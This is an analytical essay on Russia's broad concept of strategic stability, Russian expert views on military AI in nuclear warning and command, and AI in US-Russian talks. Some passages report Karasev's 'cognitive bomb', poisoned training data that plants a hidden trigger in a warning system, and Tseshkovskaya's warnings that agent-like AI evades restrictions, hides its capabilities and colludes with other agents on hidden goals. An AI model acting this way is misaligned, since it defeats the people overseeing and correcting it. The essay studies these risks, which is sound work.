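# Russia's broad concept of strategic stability and its view of military AI

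## What Russia means by strategic stability

In its original, narrow sense, strategic stability is a condition in which neither of two nuclear powers has an incentive to strike first with nuclear weapons. Russia uses the term more broadly, to take in every means, nuclear or not, offensive or defensive, that can affect the strategic balance. These include missile defence, accurate long-range missiles with conventional warheads, and weapons in space. American and Russian negotiators have disagreed over the two senses for more than a decade, and the difference now affects which military uses of artificial intelligence (AI) are considered relevant to strategic stability. The narrow sense draws attention to AI in nuclear warning and command systems, while the broad sense could cover almost any military use of AI.

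### First strike, second strike and the 1990 definition

The vocabulary comes from the Cold War. A first strike is an opening attack on the other side's nuclear forces, in the hope of destroying so many of them that the retaliation will be bearable. A second strike is that retaliation, carried out with whatever weapons survive. Strategists call an attack on weapons and command systems counterforce, to distinguish it from an attack on cities. A state with a secure second-strike capability can wait out an ambiguous warning because it loses little by waiting. If it lacks that capability, it has to consider firing early, and its rival, knowing this, has to consider firing even earlier.

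The Russian arms-control scholar Alexey Arbatov (2019), in *Nuclear Deterrence*, traces the idea of strategic stability to analysts at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, in the late 1950s. Robert McNamara, then US defence secretary, gave it official form in 1967, when he argued that the United States and the Soviet Union would both gain from an agreement to limit offensive and defensive forces together. The two governments acted on that logic in 1972 by signing SALT I, which limited offensive missiles, and the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited the defences against them.

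The United States and the Soviet Union later agreed on a definition of strategic stability in a joint statement of 1 June 1990 (George H.W. Bush Presidential Library, 1990). They undertook to seek agreements that would "improve survivability, remove incentives for a nuclear first strike" and establish an appropriate relationship between offensive and defensive arms. They would give priority to systems that an attacker cannot easily destroy and put fewer warheads on each missile. Arbatov explains that putting many warheads on each missile gives an advantage to whoever fires first, because one missile can hit several enemy missiles at their bases, and those may carry many more warheads than the attacker has used.

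The 1990 definition is narrow about the danger, a nuclear first strike, but broader about what might lead to one. It included missile defence from the start. Russian officials later added conventional precision strike, meaning accurate long-range attack with non-nuclear warheads, and then a series of political conditions.

### How the Russian texts widened the term

Russia's broader concept of strategic stability first appears in its Military Doctrine, the public document that sets out the state's official views on war and defence. The February 2010 edition (Russian Federation, 2010) did not define strategic stability, but it listed among the main external dangers attempts to "undermine strategic stability", "strategic missile defense systems undermining global stability", the militarisation of space and "strategic nonnuclear precision weapon systems". It also set Russia the task "to maintain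 strategic stability and the nuclear deterrence potential at an adequate level". Its passages on modern warfare covered drones, autonomous craft at sea and robotic weapons but did not mention AI.

In that edition, Moscow already looked beyond weapons, mentioning the undermining of strategic stability in the same clause as attempts to destabilise "individual states and regions". In *Stability by Any Other Name*, a comparison of Russian and American policy documents from 2010 to 2020, McDowell thinks this probably refers to the "colour revolutions" in Georgia, Ukraine and Kyrgyzstan. If so, Moscow could see a change of government in a neighbouring country as the same kind of strategic problem as a missile interceptor.

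In the next edition, of December 2014, the Russian Federation (2014) mostly replaced "strategic stability" with "global and regional stability". It kept the older term in one passage on cooperation with other states, which refers to strengthening "strategic stability at global and regional levels". The list of weapons became more specific and now included "implementation of the global strike concept", a reference to American plans for hitting distant targets quickly with conventional warheads. RAND's *Russia's New Military Doctrine* (2015) noted that no earlier doctrine had named global strike. Russia also promised to resist attempts to "achieve military superiority" through missile defence, weapons in space or conventional precision weapons. This edition again mentioned robotic weapons and computerised command systems but not AI.

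Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping gave the broadest definition in a declaration they signed in Beijing in June 2016. In the English wording that McDowell gives, they complained that the world usually treated strategic stability as "a purely military concept in the field of nuclear weapons". The Russian text, which their envoys circulated as the United Nations' *Письмо представителей Китая и Российской Федерации при Организации Объединенных Наций* (2016), a letter to the Secretary-General, redefines the term as a condition of international relations with a political and a military part. Politically, states obey the UN Charter on the use of force, respect one another's legitimate interests and stay out of one another's politics. Militarily, they keep their forces to the minimum that security requires and avoid building up arms or enlarging alliances in ways that others might find threatening. The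 two presidents named American missile defence systems in Europe and Asia, global strike and space weapons, but did not mention AI. A joint statement in June 2019, which reached the UN as the United Nations' *Letter dated 7 June 2019 from the Permanent Representative of China* (2019), came a little closer to AI by warning that new science and technology, once put to military use, might have "an adverse impact on global strategic stability".

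In June 2020 Putin approved the Basic Principles of State Policy on Nuclear Deterrence. *Russia Releases Nuclear Deterrence Policy* (Bugos, 2020) describes this as the first time Russia had consolidated its nuclear deterrence policy and made it public. The document never uses the words "strategic stability" or mentions AI, but its list of dangers that nuclear weapons are meant to neutralise still reflects the broad concept. In CNA's English translation, *Foundations of State Policy of the Russian Federation* (2020), the list includes missile defence, "high-precision conventional and hypersonic weapons, unmanned combat aerial vehicles" and directed energy weapons.

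Putin replaced the paper in November 2024. The official English version, the Russian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Fundamentals of State Policy of the Russian Federation on Nuclear Deterrence* (2024), has much the same list, but replaces the aerial vehicles with "unmanned combat vehicles of various basing modes", which include machines on land and at sea. It, too, mentions neither strategic stability nor AI. It also drops compliance with Russia's international arms control obligations, which in 2020 had been listed first among the principles of nuclear deterrence.

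The first statement in the series to mention AI is the Russian-Chinese statement on global strategic stability of May 2025, published in English by the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs as *Joint Statement by the People's Republic of China and the Russian Federation* (2025). The two governments called for work on "all the main factors affecting global strategic stability". They attacked the American "Golden Dome" missile defence programme as a refusal to recognise the "inseparable interrelationship" between offensive and defensive strategic arms. In the only sentence on AI, they called for further cooperation over its military application, above all in the UN expert group on lethal autonomous weapons. That sentence appears among the paragraphs on treaties and negotiations, next to biological and chemical weapons, rather than among those on the weapons that Moscow and Beijing accuse others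 of using to upset the balance.

### The case for the broad sense

The same statement contains the clearest official account of what Russia fears. Moscow and Beijing describe an attacker that first uses conventional precision weapons, alone or together with nuclear ones, to destroy as much of the other side's forces as it can. It then relies on air and missile defences to stop "a radically weakened retaliatory strike". Precision weapons will miss some targets, and no existing defence could stop a full Russian salvo, but neither has to be decisive alone because each makes the other more useful.

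A simple formula shows how. The numbers here are illustrative and describe no real arsenal.

Warheads arriving = N × s − I

Suppose a country holds 1,000 warheads and the attacker's defences can intercept 100. If 30% of the warheads survive the first strike, the country launches 300 and 200 arrive. If 15% survive, it launches 150 and 50 arrive, so halving the survival rate cuts retaliation by three quarters. If 10% survive, none arrive. Retaliation falls faster than survival because the defences intercept a fixed number of warheads, which is a tenth of a salvo of 1,000 but two thirds of a salvo of 150.

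| Illustrative case | N | s | I | Arriving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1,000 | 0.30 | 100 | 200 |
| Survival halved | 1,000 | 0.15 | 100 | 50 |
| Survival halved, no missile defence | 1,000 | 0.15 | 0 | 150 |
| Arsenal halved by treaty | 500 | 0.30 | 100 | 50 |
| Survival halved, arsenal doubled in response | 2,000 | 0.15 | 100 | 200 |

How many warheads are enough is a matter of judgement. Kaushal and Dolzikova (2025) write in *The Evolution of Russian Nuclear Doctrine* that the US standard for unacceptable damage during the Cold War was the ability to deliver 400 warheads against the Soviet homeland, and that Harold Brown, who later became defence secretary, lowered the figure to 200. They describe Russian standards as roughly similar. By the lower standard, a country whose deliverable warheads fell from 200 to 50 would go from having just enough to having far too few. Kaushal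 and Dolzikova also point out that counterforce can be credible without destroying every weapon, so long as the victim can no longer be certain of inflicting unacceptable damage.

An attacker that uses conventional warheads keeps its whole nuclear arsenal in reserve. The victim must then decide whether to answer a non-nuclear attack with nuclear weapons, knowing that the attacker would retaliate with its own. Read literally, the narrow definition does not cover this case, because the first strike is not nuclear. But a state that expects to lose its deterrent in this way has a reason to use it early. Putin has made this reasoning policy. The 2020 and 2024 Basic Principles both include, among the conditions for nuclear use, hostile action against critical state or military infrastructure whose loss would disrupt a response by Russia's nuclear forces. A conventional strike could therefore create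 the incentive that the 1990 statement was meant to remove. This is Moscow's best argument, because it derives the need to count precision weapons from the narrow definition itself.

Russia's broad concept of strategic stability also explains why American restraint in one area has failed to reassure it. In 2010 the Obama administration planned to reduce the role of nuclear weapons and reassure its allies with missile defences and conventional forces instead. McDowell observes that Russia regarded these systems as the most destabilising, so the policy gave Russia another reason to build missiles that could defeat them.

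Russia's arms-control aim follows from the formula. A treaty that limits only N leaves the other side free to change s and I, and the table shows that halving the arsenal can do as much harm as halving its survival rate. Russia therefore wants to limit everything together. Its 2016 Foreign Policy Concept made further nuclear reductions conditional on taking into account "all factors affecting global strategic stability, without exception". *Disruptive Technologies as a Source of Strategic Destabilization* (Stefanovich, 2025) summarises the goal as one regime for all strategic weapons, nuclear and non-nuclear, offensive and defensive, with the emphasis on removing incentives for a first strike. New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian strategic nuclear forces, set no ceiling on missile defences. It expired on 5 February 2026.

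### Objections and replies

Some of the most serious criticism comes from inside Russia. Arbatov and Vladimir Dvorkin, a retired Russian general, defend the 1990 definition. Arbatov thinks that attention to missile defence, precision weapons and cyber threats has obscured the nuclear relationship itself. He argued in 2019 that the balance had become far more stable by the 1990 criteria. The treaties had cut permitted warheads about six-fold since the end of the 1980s, and the average load had fallen from five warheads per delivery system to two. The share of more survivable weapons in the two arsenals had risen from 30–40% to 60–70%.

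Arbatov also cites models of a nuclear exchange in which, under realistic conditions, an attacker could destroy no more than half of the other side's forces and would have to use 20% more weapons than it destroyed. If each side had 1,000 weapons, the attacker would use 600 to destroy 500, leaving it with 400 against the other side's 500.

A defender of the broad sense can answer that these models describe a nuclear exchange, in which the attacker uses up nuclear weapons. In a conventional attack, the attacker in the example would still have all 1,000. This is fair, but it does not show that a conventional attack could succeed. If well over half of Russia's weapons are of the kinds that are hardest to destroy, an attacker could bring survival down to 15% only by destroying most of those too, before Moscow orders a launch. The Carnegie Endowment (2014) published the judgement that Russia could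 feel "absolutely confident" in its nuclear deterrent for the foreseeable future. Kaushal and Dolzikova are less confident, and say Russian fears sharpened after 2017, but they too say that Russia will not necessarily lose its second-strike capability. It can still turn to mobile launchers, new medium-range missiles and anti-satellite weapons.

Missile defence raises a similar doubt, since it has had limited success so far. If the defence stops 20 warheads instead of 100, halving survival cuts the number arriving from 280 to 130, only slightly more than the 50 per cent drop that would occur with no defence. McDowell accepts that many doubt the technology, but replies that present performance matters less than the belief that the systems might one day work. Military planners do have to think that way, because missiles and submarines stay in service for decades. Changes in the stated purpose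 of American missile defence also strengthen Russia's argument. In 2010 Washington said that its missile defences were meant for emerging regional threats and not for the strategic balance with Russia. Golden Dome, as Moscow and Beijing pointed out in 2025, is also meant to stop missiles from "peer and near-peer adversaries".

Russia itself has the kinds of weapons it complains about. Both editions of the Military Doctrine provide for the use of precision weapons as part of strategic deterrence, and Stefanovich credits Russia with leading the world in deploying hypersonic weapons. Yet the Basic Principles treat such weapons as a danger only when a potential adversary has them. Fink (2017) offers a partial defence of Russia in *The Evolving Russian Concept of Strategic Deterrence*, arguing that it did not then have enough conventional missiles to threaten the full range of Western counterforce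 targets. Its military writers envisaged limited strikes on vital military and economic sites to persuade an opponent to stop, and they saw this as a way to rely less on nuclear weapons early in a conflict. On that account, the Russian missiles did not pose the same kind of threat as the American ones. But Fink also warned that they raised the risk of unintended escalation. Many of them can carry either nuclear or conventional warheads, and an opponent under attack could not easily tell which were being used. A regime for all strategic weapons would have to limit these missiles too, and Moscow's willingness to accept such limits would show its sincerity better than any definition could.

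The remaining charge is that Russia uses the breadth of its concept as a bargaining tool. A government that insists on discussing every factor can refuse any agreement, because some factor will always be missing. The best evidence for this comes from McDowell, who writes that if the political conditions of 2016 belong to strategic stability, talks on all its factors would require Washington to reverse its policy on several major points, including its use of sanctions and its opposition to the annexation of Crimea. Russia could not expect to obtain those changes through an arms treaty.

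Russia's heavy spending on weapons designed to defeat missile defences suggests that its concern is more than a negotiating pose. Kaushal and Dolzikova also find the fear of counterforce in Russian military journals and procurement plans, as well as in speeches to foreigners. The United States, too, has applied the term "strategic stability" to more than nuclear arms. The Obama administration's 2010 Nuclear Posture Review, the periodic statement of US nuclear policy, called alliances and broad political relationships "the foundation of strategic stability and security". The charge of posturing is strongest against Russia's political conditions. The retaliation formula includes precision strike and missile defence but not non-interference or the enlargement of alliances, and a negotiator could take up the two military issues without conceding anything on the political ones.

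## Where Russian analysts place AI: Kozyulin, the PIR Center and others

The official texts that define strategic stability hardly mention AI, so Russian analysts have had to work out for themselves where AI fits in the concept. They see two ways it could affect the chance of nuclear war. AI might help an attacker find and destroy nuclear forces, or intercept the missiles that survive. It might also change how quickly and reliably a government under attack can decide what to do.

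Several of these analysts have worked or published with the PIR Center, a Moscow think tank on arms control and nonproliferation that holds seminars with MGIMO, the Foreign Ministry's university. It published McDowell's comparison of Russian and American policy documents. McDowell took a master's degree that the centre ran with MGIMO and the Middlebury Institute in California.

Vadim Kozyulin writes on military AI for the PIR Center, with which he has worked since 1994. He graduated from MGIMO in 1990 and served in the Soviet and then the Russian Foreign Ministry. According to the PIR Center's profile page, *Vadim Kozyulin*, he is now a consultant to the centre, a member of its executive board and a chief researcher at the Foreign Ministry's Diplomatic Academy. He also sits on the State Duma's expert council on international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war. These posts put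 him close to Russian officials, but he writes in his own name.

### Finding and destroying nuclear forces

Kozyulin set out his view of AI and nuclear risk in two papers in late 2019, when he directed the PIR Center's project on emerging technologies. One is a chapter in Saalman's *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (2019), a collection from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). The other, in Russian, is *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Sphere* (Kozyulin, 2019). Both describe three dangers: autonomous weapons that act without meaningful human control, the undermining of strategic stability, and the gradual transfer of intelligence analysis and command to software. He complained that the public had noticed only the autonomous weapons.

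He started from the 1990 definition of strategic stability. In the SIPRI chapter, he wrote that military AI undermines stability if it makes a first strike more effective and gives the attacker a way to avoid retaliation. He thought it could do both by improving missile defence, cyberattack, electronic jamming, and hypersonic and space weapons. In the Russian paper, he added that autonomous craft were making the oceans more transparent and might one day find and follow ballistic missile submarines. These submarines are the hardest part of a nuclear force to find, so a state whose submarines could be tracked would lose much of its second-strike capability.

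Kozyulin's reasoning follows from the definition, but his evidence was thin. His examples included the American X-37B spaceplane, an experimental hypersonic vehicle and the B61-12, an accurate nuclear bomb with a reduced yield. He did not show that any of them depended on AI, and the submarine hunting he described was a forecast. In *Cyber Factors of Strategic Stability* (2020), Karasev found almost no specific examples of military AI then and no serious evidence that the proposed systems would work as hoped. That had changed by autumn 2025, when Dmitry Stefanovich, Karasev's colleague at the Russian Academy of Sciences, wrote in *Nuclear Weapons*, a chapter in PIR Center's yearbook, that AI was already in use to improve targeting.

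In his article on disruptive technologies, Stefanovich sorts new military technologies into three categories. Support technologies, such as supercomputers and satellites, help armed forces to plan operations, aim weapons and maintain a nuclear arsenal without live tests. Combat technologies are weapons and their engines, especially hypersonic ones. Universal technologies can go into almost anything, and they include machine learning for analysing large amounts of data and AI in logistics. The scheme helps to explain why AI is so difficult for arms control. Inspectors can count hypersonic missiles, but the same image-recognition software might be used in a search for missile launchers, an early-warning centre or a supply depot.

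He thinks no new technology is strictly stabilising or destabilising. The effect depends on the scenario in which a state uses it and on how threatening a rival finds it, and nearly every move provokes a countermove. He gives the example of American missile defence. Russia built delivery vehicles in response, and Washington then cited them to justify developing its own arsenal. In the yearbook chapter he applies the idea to AI. An attacker can use AI to find targets, disable missiles before launch and tell warheads from decoys. A defender can use it to strengthen early warning and nuclear communications, which makes retaliation more certain.

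The retaliation formula shows how these effects might cancel out. In its starting case, 200 of 1,000 warheads arrive. Suppose that AI helps the attacker find more launchers, which cuts survival from 30% to 25%, and helps its interceptors ignore decoys, so that they stop 150 warheads instead of 100. Then 100 arrive. But if better warning lets the defender launch another 10% of its original force before the attack lands, it fires 350 and 200 arrive again. These numbers are invented, and slightly different ones would leave more or fewer than 200 arriving. Stefanovich thinks the destabilising effects are more likely to outweigh the stabilising ones unless the major powers communicate properly.

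Stefanovich also has wartime evidence that non-nuclear weapons can reach nuclear forces. Ukrainian drones have attacked Russian heavy bombers, their airbases and early-warning radars. He does not attribute these attacks to AI. He concludes that conventional weapons are more likely to disrupt and degrade strategic targets than to destroy them completely, which takes a lot of time and ammunition. The attacks therefore support Moscow's claim that such weapons belong in the strategic balance, but give much less support to the fear of a disarming conventional strike.

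### Warning and the time to decide

In the example above, the defender can recover only by firing before the attack lands, so it must decide within minutes and rely on its sensors. Strategists call this launch on warning, and Karasev notes that it is Russia's posture. Any AI in the warning system would therefore influence the decision to use nuclear weapons, even if a human still gave the order.

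Kozyulin calls the danger "strategic time pressure". As events speed up, commanders hand data collection over to software, then analysis, then the drafting of options. In the end people might only choose a scenario and press the start button. He compared this to stock exchanges, where humans set the priorities and trading programs make thousands of transactions a day. In the Russian paper he went further, predicting that humans would at some stage slow down decision-making and that the pressure of technology would push even strategic decisions over to a machine. As a sign of this, he cited a recent American suggestion of an automatic system for using nuclear weapons, similar to Russia's Perimeter, which the West calls Dead Hand.

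He called this pressure "technological dictate", and he did not expect Russia to escape it. He wrote that Russia was spending about $48 billion a year on its entire military, while the United States spent almost $90 billion on military research and development alone. He argued that Russia could not afford an arms race but might have to join one, because a country that fails to catch up risks "falling behind forever" (English wording from PIR Center, 2019). He also warned that a weaker state would look for the most destructive asymmetric responses.

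Karasev is more hopeful about early warning. Under launch on warning, software that interprets sensor data more accurately reduces the risk of launching on a false alarm, and faster software gives people more time. But he also describes how an enemy could use bad training data to plant what he calls a "cognitive bomb", a hidden flaw that makes the system respond in a chosen way to a particular pattern. Tiny changes to a picture can already mislead image recognition. An AI warning system might therefore make fewer mistakes in peacetime but still fail in a crisis that an enemy had prepared for.

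The command systems around the AI are changing too. Karasev points out that old ones are hard to attack because they are custom-built, cut off from public networks and full of outdated parts. Modernisation removes some of that protection, and the Russian Defence Ministry had announced that its Strategic Missile Forces would switch completely to digital transmission by 2020. He quotes with interest two Western scholars, Jürgen Altmann and Frank Sauer, who wrote that when strategic stability is under threat "some remainder of human slowness is a good thing".

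Russia is also interested in these uses. In an earlier article for the Russian International Affairs Council, Stefanovich wrote that its armed forces were using AI, or planning to, in the missile-attack warning system, the circuits that control nuclear weapons, and logistics. In 2025 he wrote that Washington's efforts to impose its own idea of "meaningful human control" on nuclear AI ignore how sensitive nuclear command is and look "rather cynical". He argued this because the head of US Strategic Command had welcomed AI in nuclear command and control, and the US military was hiring private companies to supply it. He named Anduril, whose Lattice software is to process data from military satellites, including those used for early warning.

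Washington can fairly reply that a promise to keep humans in charge of nuclear use does not rule out software that sorts satellite data, and Stefanovich himself expects such software to improve warning. The charge of cynicism is therefore overstated, but it does point to a weakness in the American formula. Decision-support systems are software that sorts information or recommends actions to a human who decides. An officer who has a few minutes and sees only what such a system has selected is formally in control but may have no good reason to overrule it. Stefanovich suggests that states be more open about their procedures for using these systems, including in early warning. A rival would learn more from that than from a general promise, but governments would have to discuss a sphere that he has just called extremely sensitive.

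### Autonomous weapons and human responsibility

Kozyulin returned to the subject at a PIR Center seminar on 2 April 2026, speaking mainly about lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a further human decision. According to PIR Center (2026), he said that nobody could ban these weapons or halt their development, and that they were capable of complying with humanitarian law. He also said that people must answer for whatever AI systems do, because humans retain indirect control, and that preserving human control is crucial as AI enters command, intelligence and logistics. The centre's English report twice calls the weapons "SALW", which usually stands for small arms and light weapons, but the context makes clear that he meant autonomous weapons.

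Only the last of these claims bears directly on nuclear risk, and only if "command" and "intelligence" include nuclear command and early warning, which the report does not specify. Whether a ban is possible and whether a machine can obey the law are questions about any battlefield. Responsibility matters for war crimes, but the prospect of blame afterwards would do little to stop a launch on a false warning. The division between battlefield and nuclear questions is less clear under Russia's broad concept of strategic stability, because an autonomous submarine hunter might comply fully with humanitarian law and still threaten the other side's second-strike capability, which was Kozyulin's worry in 2019.

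His view of a ban has hardened since then. In the SIPRI chapter he called a ban a distant possibility and proposed more modest steps, such as a political declaration or a code of conduct. He also wanted to add autonomous combat aircraft to the Vienna Document, under which European and Central Asian states exchange data on their major weapons, and to include autonomous ground vehicles in any new talks on limiting conventional forces in Europe. These last two proposals would have treated autonomous weapons as hardware to count. In 2026 he still wanted states to discuss forms of control, preferably under the UN convention on inhumane weapons, but he thought discussions there had stagnated and that states first had to decide whether existing law was enough.

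Kozyulin told the seminar that "AI is merely a tool" and that the people behind it do the killing, which is hard to reconcile with his opening remark that humans were already carrying out commands issued by AI. One of his slides, headed "technological predetermination", pairs inventions with the strategies that followed them: railways, the telegraph and mass conscription with Germany's Schlieffen Plan of 1905, and aircraft with the theory of strategic bombing in 1921. If technology shapes strategy to that extent, the principle that humans are responsible will not be enough to support a rule that they must stay in control.

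Yulia Tseshkovskaya, a member of the PIR Center's advisory board and head of marketing at Evocargo, a Russian developer of driverless lorries, commented on his talk and focused instead on how AI itself can go wrong. She said that AI may mistake a civilian object for a military one, and that human values are extremely hard to express in terms a machine can use. She also said that the more intelligent and agent-like a system becomes, the more cleverly it gets round its restrictions. On this view, a machine can act against its operator's intentions, and holding the operator responsible does not solve the problem.

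She had gone further at a seminar in December 2025, warning that a system might conceal that it had surpassed human intelligence and then improve itself faster than people could follow (PIR Center, 2025). When a student asked whether several AI agents could keep one another in check, she cited the American AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and replied that the agents might detect each other's hidden goals and cooperate. These warnings concerned future systems, and she gave no military example. She also thought it unlikely that AI would replace officers entirely in the coming decades, and said that Russia was still working on basic technology and computing capacity. But her point about restrictions applies even without superintelligence, to any command or intelligence system that pursues a goal with some independence. Kozyulin's demand for human control assumes that such a system will respect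 the limits people set.

### Military and diplomatic journals

The analysts discussed so far mostly write for readers interested in foreign policy and arms control. The Russian military has its own literature. Oleg Shakirov surveyed both for the European Leadership Network's *Russian thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control* (2023), one of four bibliographies on nuclear powers that the think tank commissioned. He drew mainly on military journals for early warning, the command of nuclear forces and the auxiliary work of managing them, and on international-relations journals for strategic stability and arms control. The two groups of authors rarely overlap. Military authors concentrate on technical problems, while the others approach the same problems from a diplomatic and political perspective.

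Military analysts include Vasily Burenok, head of a Defence Ministry research institute. *Russian Thinking on the Role of AI in Future Warfare* (Fink, 2021), written for the NATO Defense College, reviews his work. Other military texts in the survey deal with the large amounts of contradictory data commanders must handle, or with models for diagnosing faults in missile-force equipment. One describes a case in which radars and command posts detected a launch, but personnel analysed the missile's parameters and made the final decision on whether it was valid. Diplomats debate this kind of human control, which the text treats as part of working procedure.

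Shakirov found that the debate on strategic stability tends to present AI as destabilising, and he urged states to look for stabilising uses as well. He reports a Russian concern that AI-enabled drones could attack nuclear forces or their command posts, which applies the broad concept to a specific weapon. His other recommendations include a shared glossary and "fear-mapping", in which governments list what they fear AI might do to nuclear command and then examine how to prevent it. The split he describes makes this harder, because technical experts and those who would negotiate seldom write for each other. His own career suggests how small the diplomatic side is, since the European Leadership Network's profile *Oleg Shakirov* lists earlier posts at both the PIR Center and the Diplomatic Academy.

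Earlier research had reasoned from the technical properties of AI to its effects on nuclear deterrence. In *The Impact of AI on Strategic Stability is What States Make of It* (2023), Anna Nadibaidze and Nicolò Miotto instead compared American and Russian discourse on the subject. They concluded that AI's impact on strategic stability depends on what states make of it. They define strategic stability as the absence of incentives for armed conflict between nuclear powers. This is wider than the 1990 definition because it includes conventional war, but it leaves out the political conditions that Putin and Xi added in 2016.

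This takes Stefanovich's point about perception a step further. If the effect of AI depends on what each government believes the other is doing with it, the same warning software could be reassuring or alarming, and an exercise like fear-mapping might help even before governments agree on limits. Studying discourse can show what governments fear, or want others to think they fear, but not whether a submarine-hunting system would find a submarine. In an earlier report (2022) for the Foreign Policy Research Institute (FPRI) in Philadelphia, Nadibaidze found that Russia was developing military AI partly because of a perceived need to catch up with the United States and China.

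### The official line

Russian officials have mostly discussed military AI as a capability that Russia needs. In December 2020 Putin told the Defence Ministry's board that using AI to control weapons would largely determine the outcome of future battles, and he called for more testing and training with such weapons (TASS, *AI use in controlling weaponry in future will largely determine battle outcome*). Karasev observed that the 2019 national AI strategy had left out military uses.

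The Defence Ministry filled that gap in 2022 with a concept for developing and using weapons with AI. It did not publish the concept at the time, although Russia gave the UN expert group on lethal autonomous weapons a paper under the same title in March 2023. In its 2025 submission to the UN on military AI, Russia mentioned the concept in a passage on compliance with humanitarian law and maintained that the way to deal with the problems was to apply existing law faithfully. Bendett (2023), in *Russian military debates AI development and use*, says the ministry treats AI as an aid to decisions and a means of managing uncrewed weapons, with a human in the loop. Kozyulin took similar positions on the law and human control in 2026.

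Among official statements, those on the armaments programme for 2027–2036 come closest to linking AI with nuclear forces. TASS's *Russia plans to widely use AI technologies in weapons systems* quotes the Kremlin as saying that Russia plans to use AI and other innovations widely, with strategic nuclear forces, air defence and control systems among the top priorities. The Kremlin did not explain what AI would do in the nuclear forces, so the plan could mean anything from better maintenance to the changes in warning and command that worry Karasev. In June 2026 the Russian Federation (2026) told the UN that it attached great importance to military AI as an international issue, and referred to its 2025 submission for its principles.

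On 14 October 2026 the Kremlin spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said that AI did much good but that some states were trying to turn it into a weapon, and that Russia had to be ready. He was speaking before a meeting on cybersecurity, according to *Parlamentskaya Gazeta* (2026), the Russian parliament's newspaper, and did not mention nuclear weapons. Earlier that month the prime minister, Mikhail Mishustin, had said that the government would decide when sensitive sectors, including critical infrastructure, must use only Russian AI models. Stefanovich noticed that governments tend to present a new technology as a priority when their own forces develop it and as a threat when an adversary does, and Peskov's remark fits this pattern.

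## AI in the US-Russian talks, 2021 to 2026

At their Geneva summit on 16 June 2021, Joe Biden and Vladimir Putin agreed to open the Strategic Stability Dialogue, a bilateral forum in which their governments could have taken up military AI. According to an American official, AI came up at the first meeting, but the two governments left it out of their joint statements. Washington broke off the dialogue after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. The subject came back in November 2026, when a newspaper reported that Russian, Chinese and American officials were discussing AI in nuclear command before a summit in the Chinese city of Shenzhen.

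### The Geneva summit and the first round

The White House's *U.S.-Russia Presidential Joint Statement on Strategic Stability* is three paragraphs long. In it, the presidents welcomed the recent extension of New START and reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", a formula Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev used in 1985. They promised a dialogue to "lay the groundwork for future arms control and risk reduction measures". They did not define strategic stability or mention AI or any other technology.

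This left each side free to bring its own list of topics. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Arms Control After the Biden-Putin Summit* (2021) interpreted the promise as covering nuclear weapons outside New START and other factors that could affect the risk of nuclear use. *U.S., Russia Agree to Strategic Stability Dialogue* (Reif and Bugos, 2021) describes how much the two lists differed. A week before the summit, the Russian foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, had called for discussion of anything that affects strategic stability. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, listed a successor to New START and Russia's new nuclear systems as topics, and said the two sides would decide about space and cyberspace "as we go forward".

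Biden came closest to mentioning AI at his press conference after the summit, when he said he wanted a mechanism to control new weapons that "reduce the times of response, that raise the prospects of accidental war". He gave no examples. AI used in warning or targeting could have that effect, but so could a hypersonic missile.

Delegations led by Wendy Sherman, the US deputy secretary of state, and Sergei Ryabkov, a Russian deputy foreign minister, met in Geneva on 28 July. Afterwards an anonymous senior State Department official told reporters that the two sides had touched on space and on the strategic implications of AI and cyberspace policy. Reif and Bugos (2021), in *U.S., Russia Expected to Continue Stability Talks*, took this as a hint about subjects for future working groups. The official's account is the best evidence that AI was ever part of the dialogue, but it comes from one person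 on the US side. The State Department's spokesman and the Russian Foreign Ministry both gave general on-the-record summaries of the meeting that didn't mention AI.

Another report of the same round, the Reuters story that the Inquirer carried as *U.S., Russia hold nuclear talks in Geneva after summit push*, adds little confirmation. It quotes a senior official on "new emerging technologies that can upset strategic stability", but the example in the next sentence, AI-controlled weapons, is the reporter's and not the official's. The story also quotes Andrey Baklitskiy, a researcher at MGIMO, who called the round "just meet and greet".

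According to the State Department official, the Russians raised missile defence and the Americans replied that their defences were meant for Iran and North Korea. Both governments thus had a known position on missile defence by the end of July, but neither had said what it wanted from the other on AI.

### A working group for "strategic effects"

At the second round, on 30 September, the delegations set up two expert groups. The first was to work out the principles and objectives of future arms control. The second was the "Working Group on Capabilities and Actions with Strategic Effects", according to the joint statement quoted by TASS (2021). A senior US official called the discussion "detailed and dynamic" but offered no specifics, KSAT (2021) reported.

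The second group's name suited both governments because it defined the group's subject by the effects of weapons. New START limits deployed warheads and the missiles and bombers that carry them. The working groups that the Trump administration agreed with Moscow in 2020 covered nuclear warheads and doctrine, verification, and space. A group on anything with "strategic effects" could also discuss a conventional missile that destroys a silo, or an interceptor that stops a retaliatory warhead. That scope is very close to the Russian concept of strategic stability. The name also let the Americans discuss the fast new weapons that worried Biden without conceding in writing that missile defence was negotiable.

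The focus on effects also suited technologies that cannot be counted. "Capabilities" can include software, and "actions" can include jamming a satellite or breaking into a command network. A group that started from effects could have covered software used to find missile launchers and left out the same software used in a supply depot.

It is unclear whether the group would have discussed AI. Bugos (2021), in *U.S., Russia Establish Strategic Stability Groups*, suggested that it might discuss tactical nuclear weapons and long-range precision weapons, including hypersonic ones, but she did not suggest AI. Ryabkov said on 1 October that the American ideas were still "immature" because the Biden administration had not finished its Nuclear Posture Review. On 2 December, two months after the governments created the groups, he said that officials were still working intensively on the groups' agenda.

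The clearest call that autumn to bring AI into arms control came from NATO's secretary general, Jens Stoltenberg, who was not part of the talks. On 6 September he said that the alliance wanted arms control to cover AI and autonomous platforms (Arms Control Association, 2021). Bonnie Jenkins, the under secretary of state for arms control and a member of the American delegation, addressed NATO on the same day. The association reports her aims as limiting new intercontinental delivery systems, covering all nuclear warheads, and keeping New START's ceilings.

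### Cyberattack had a channel of its own

Some Russian experts wanted the dialogue to cover digital threats to nuclear forces. Natalia Romashkina, who heads the information security division at IMEMO, an institute of the Russian Academy of Sciences, argued for this in *Impact of ICT on the Level of Strategic Stability* (2022), a paper for the Stimson Center, an American think tank. She proposed a politically binding document in which states would give up cyberattacks on one another's strategic control systems, to prevent an unintended nuclear exchange. She noted that Russia and the United States still had no common understanding of the term "strategic stability".

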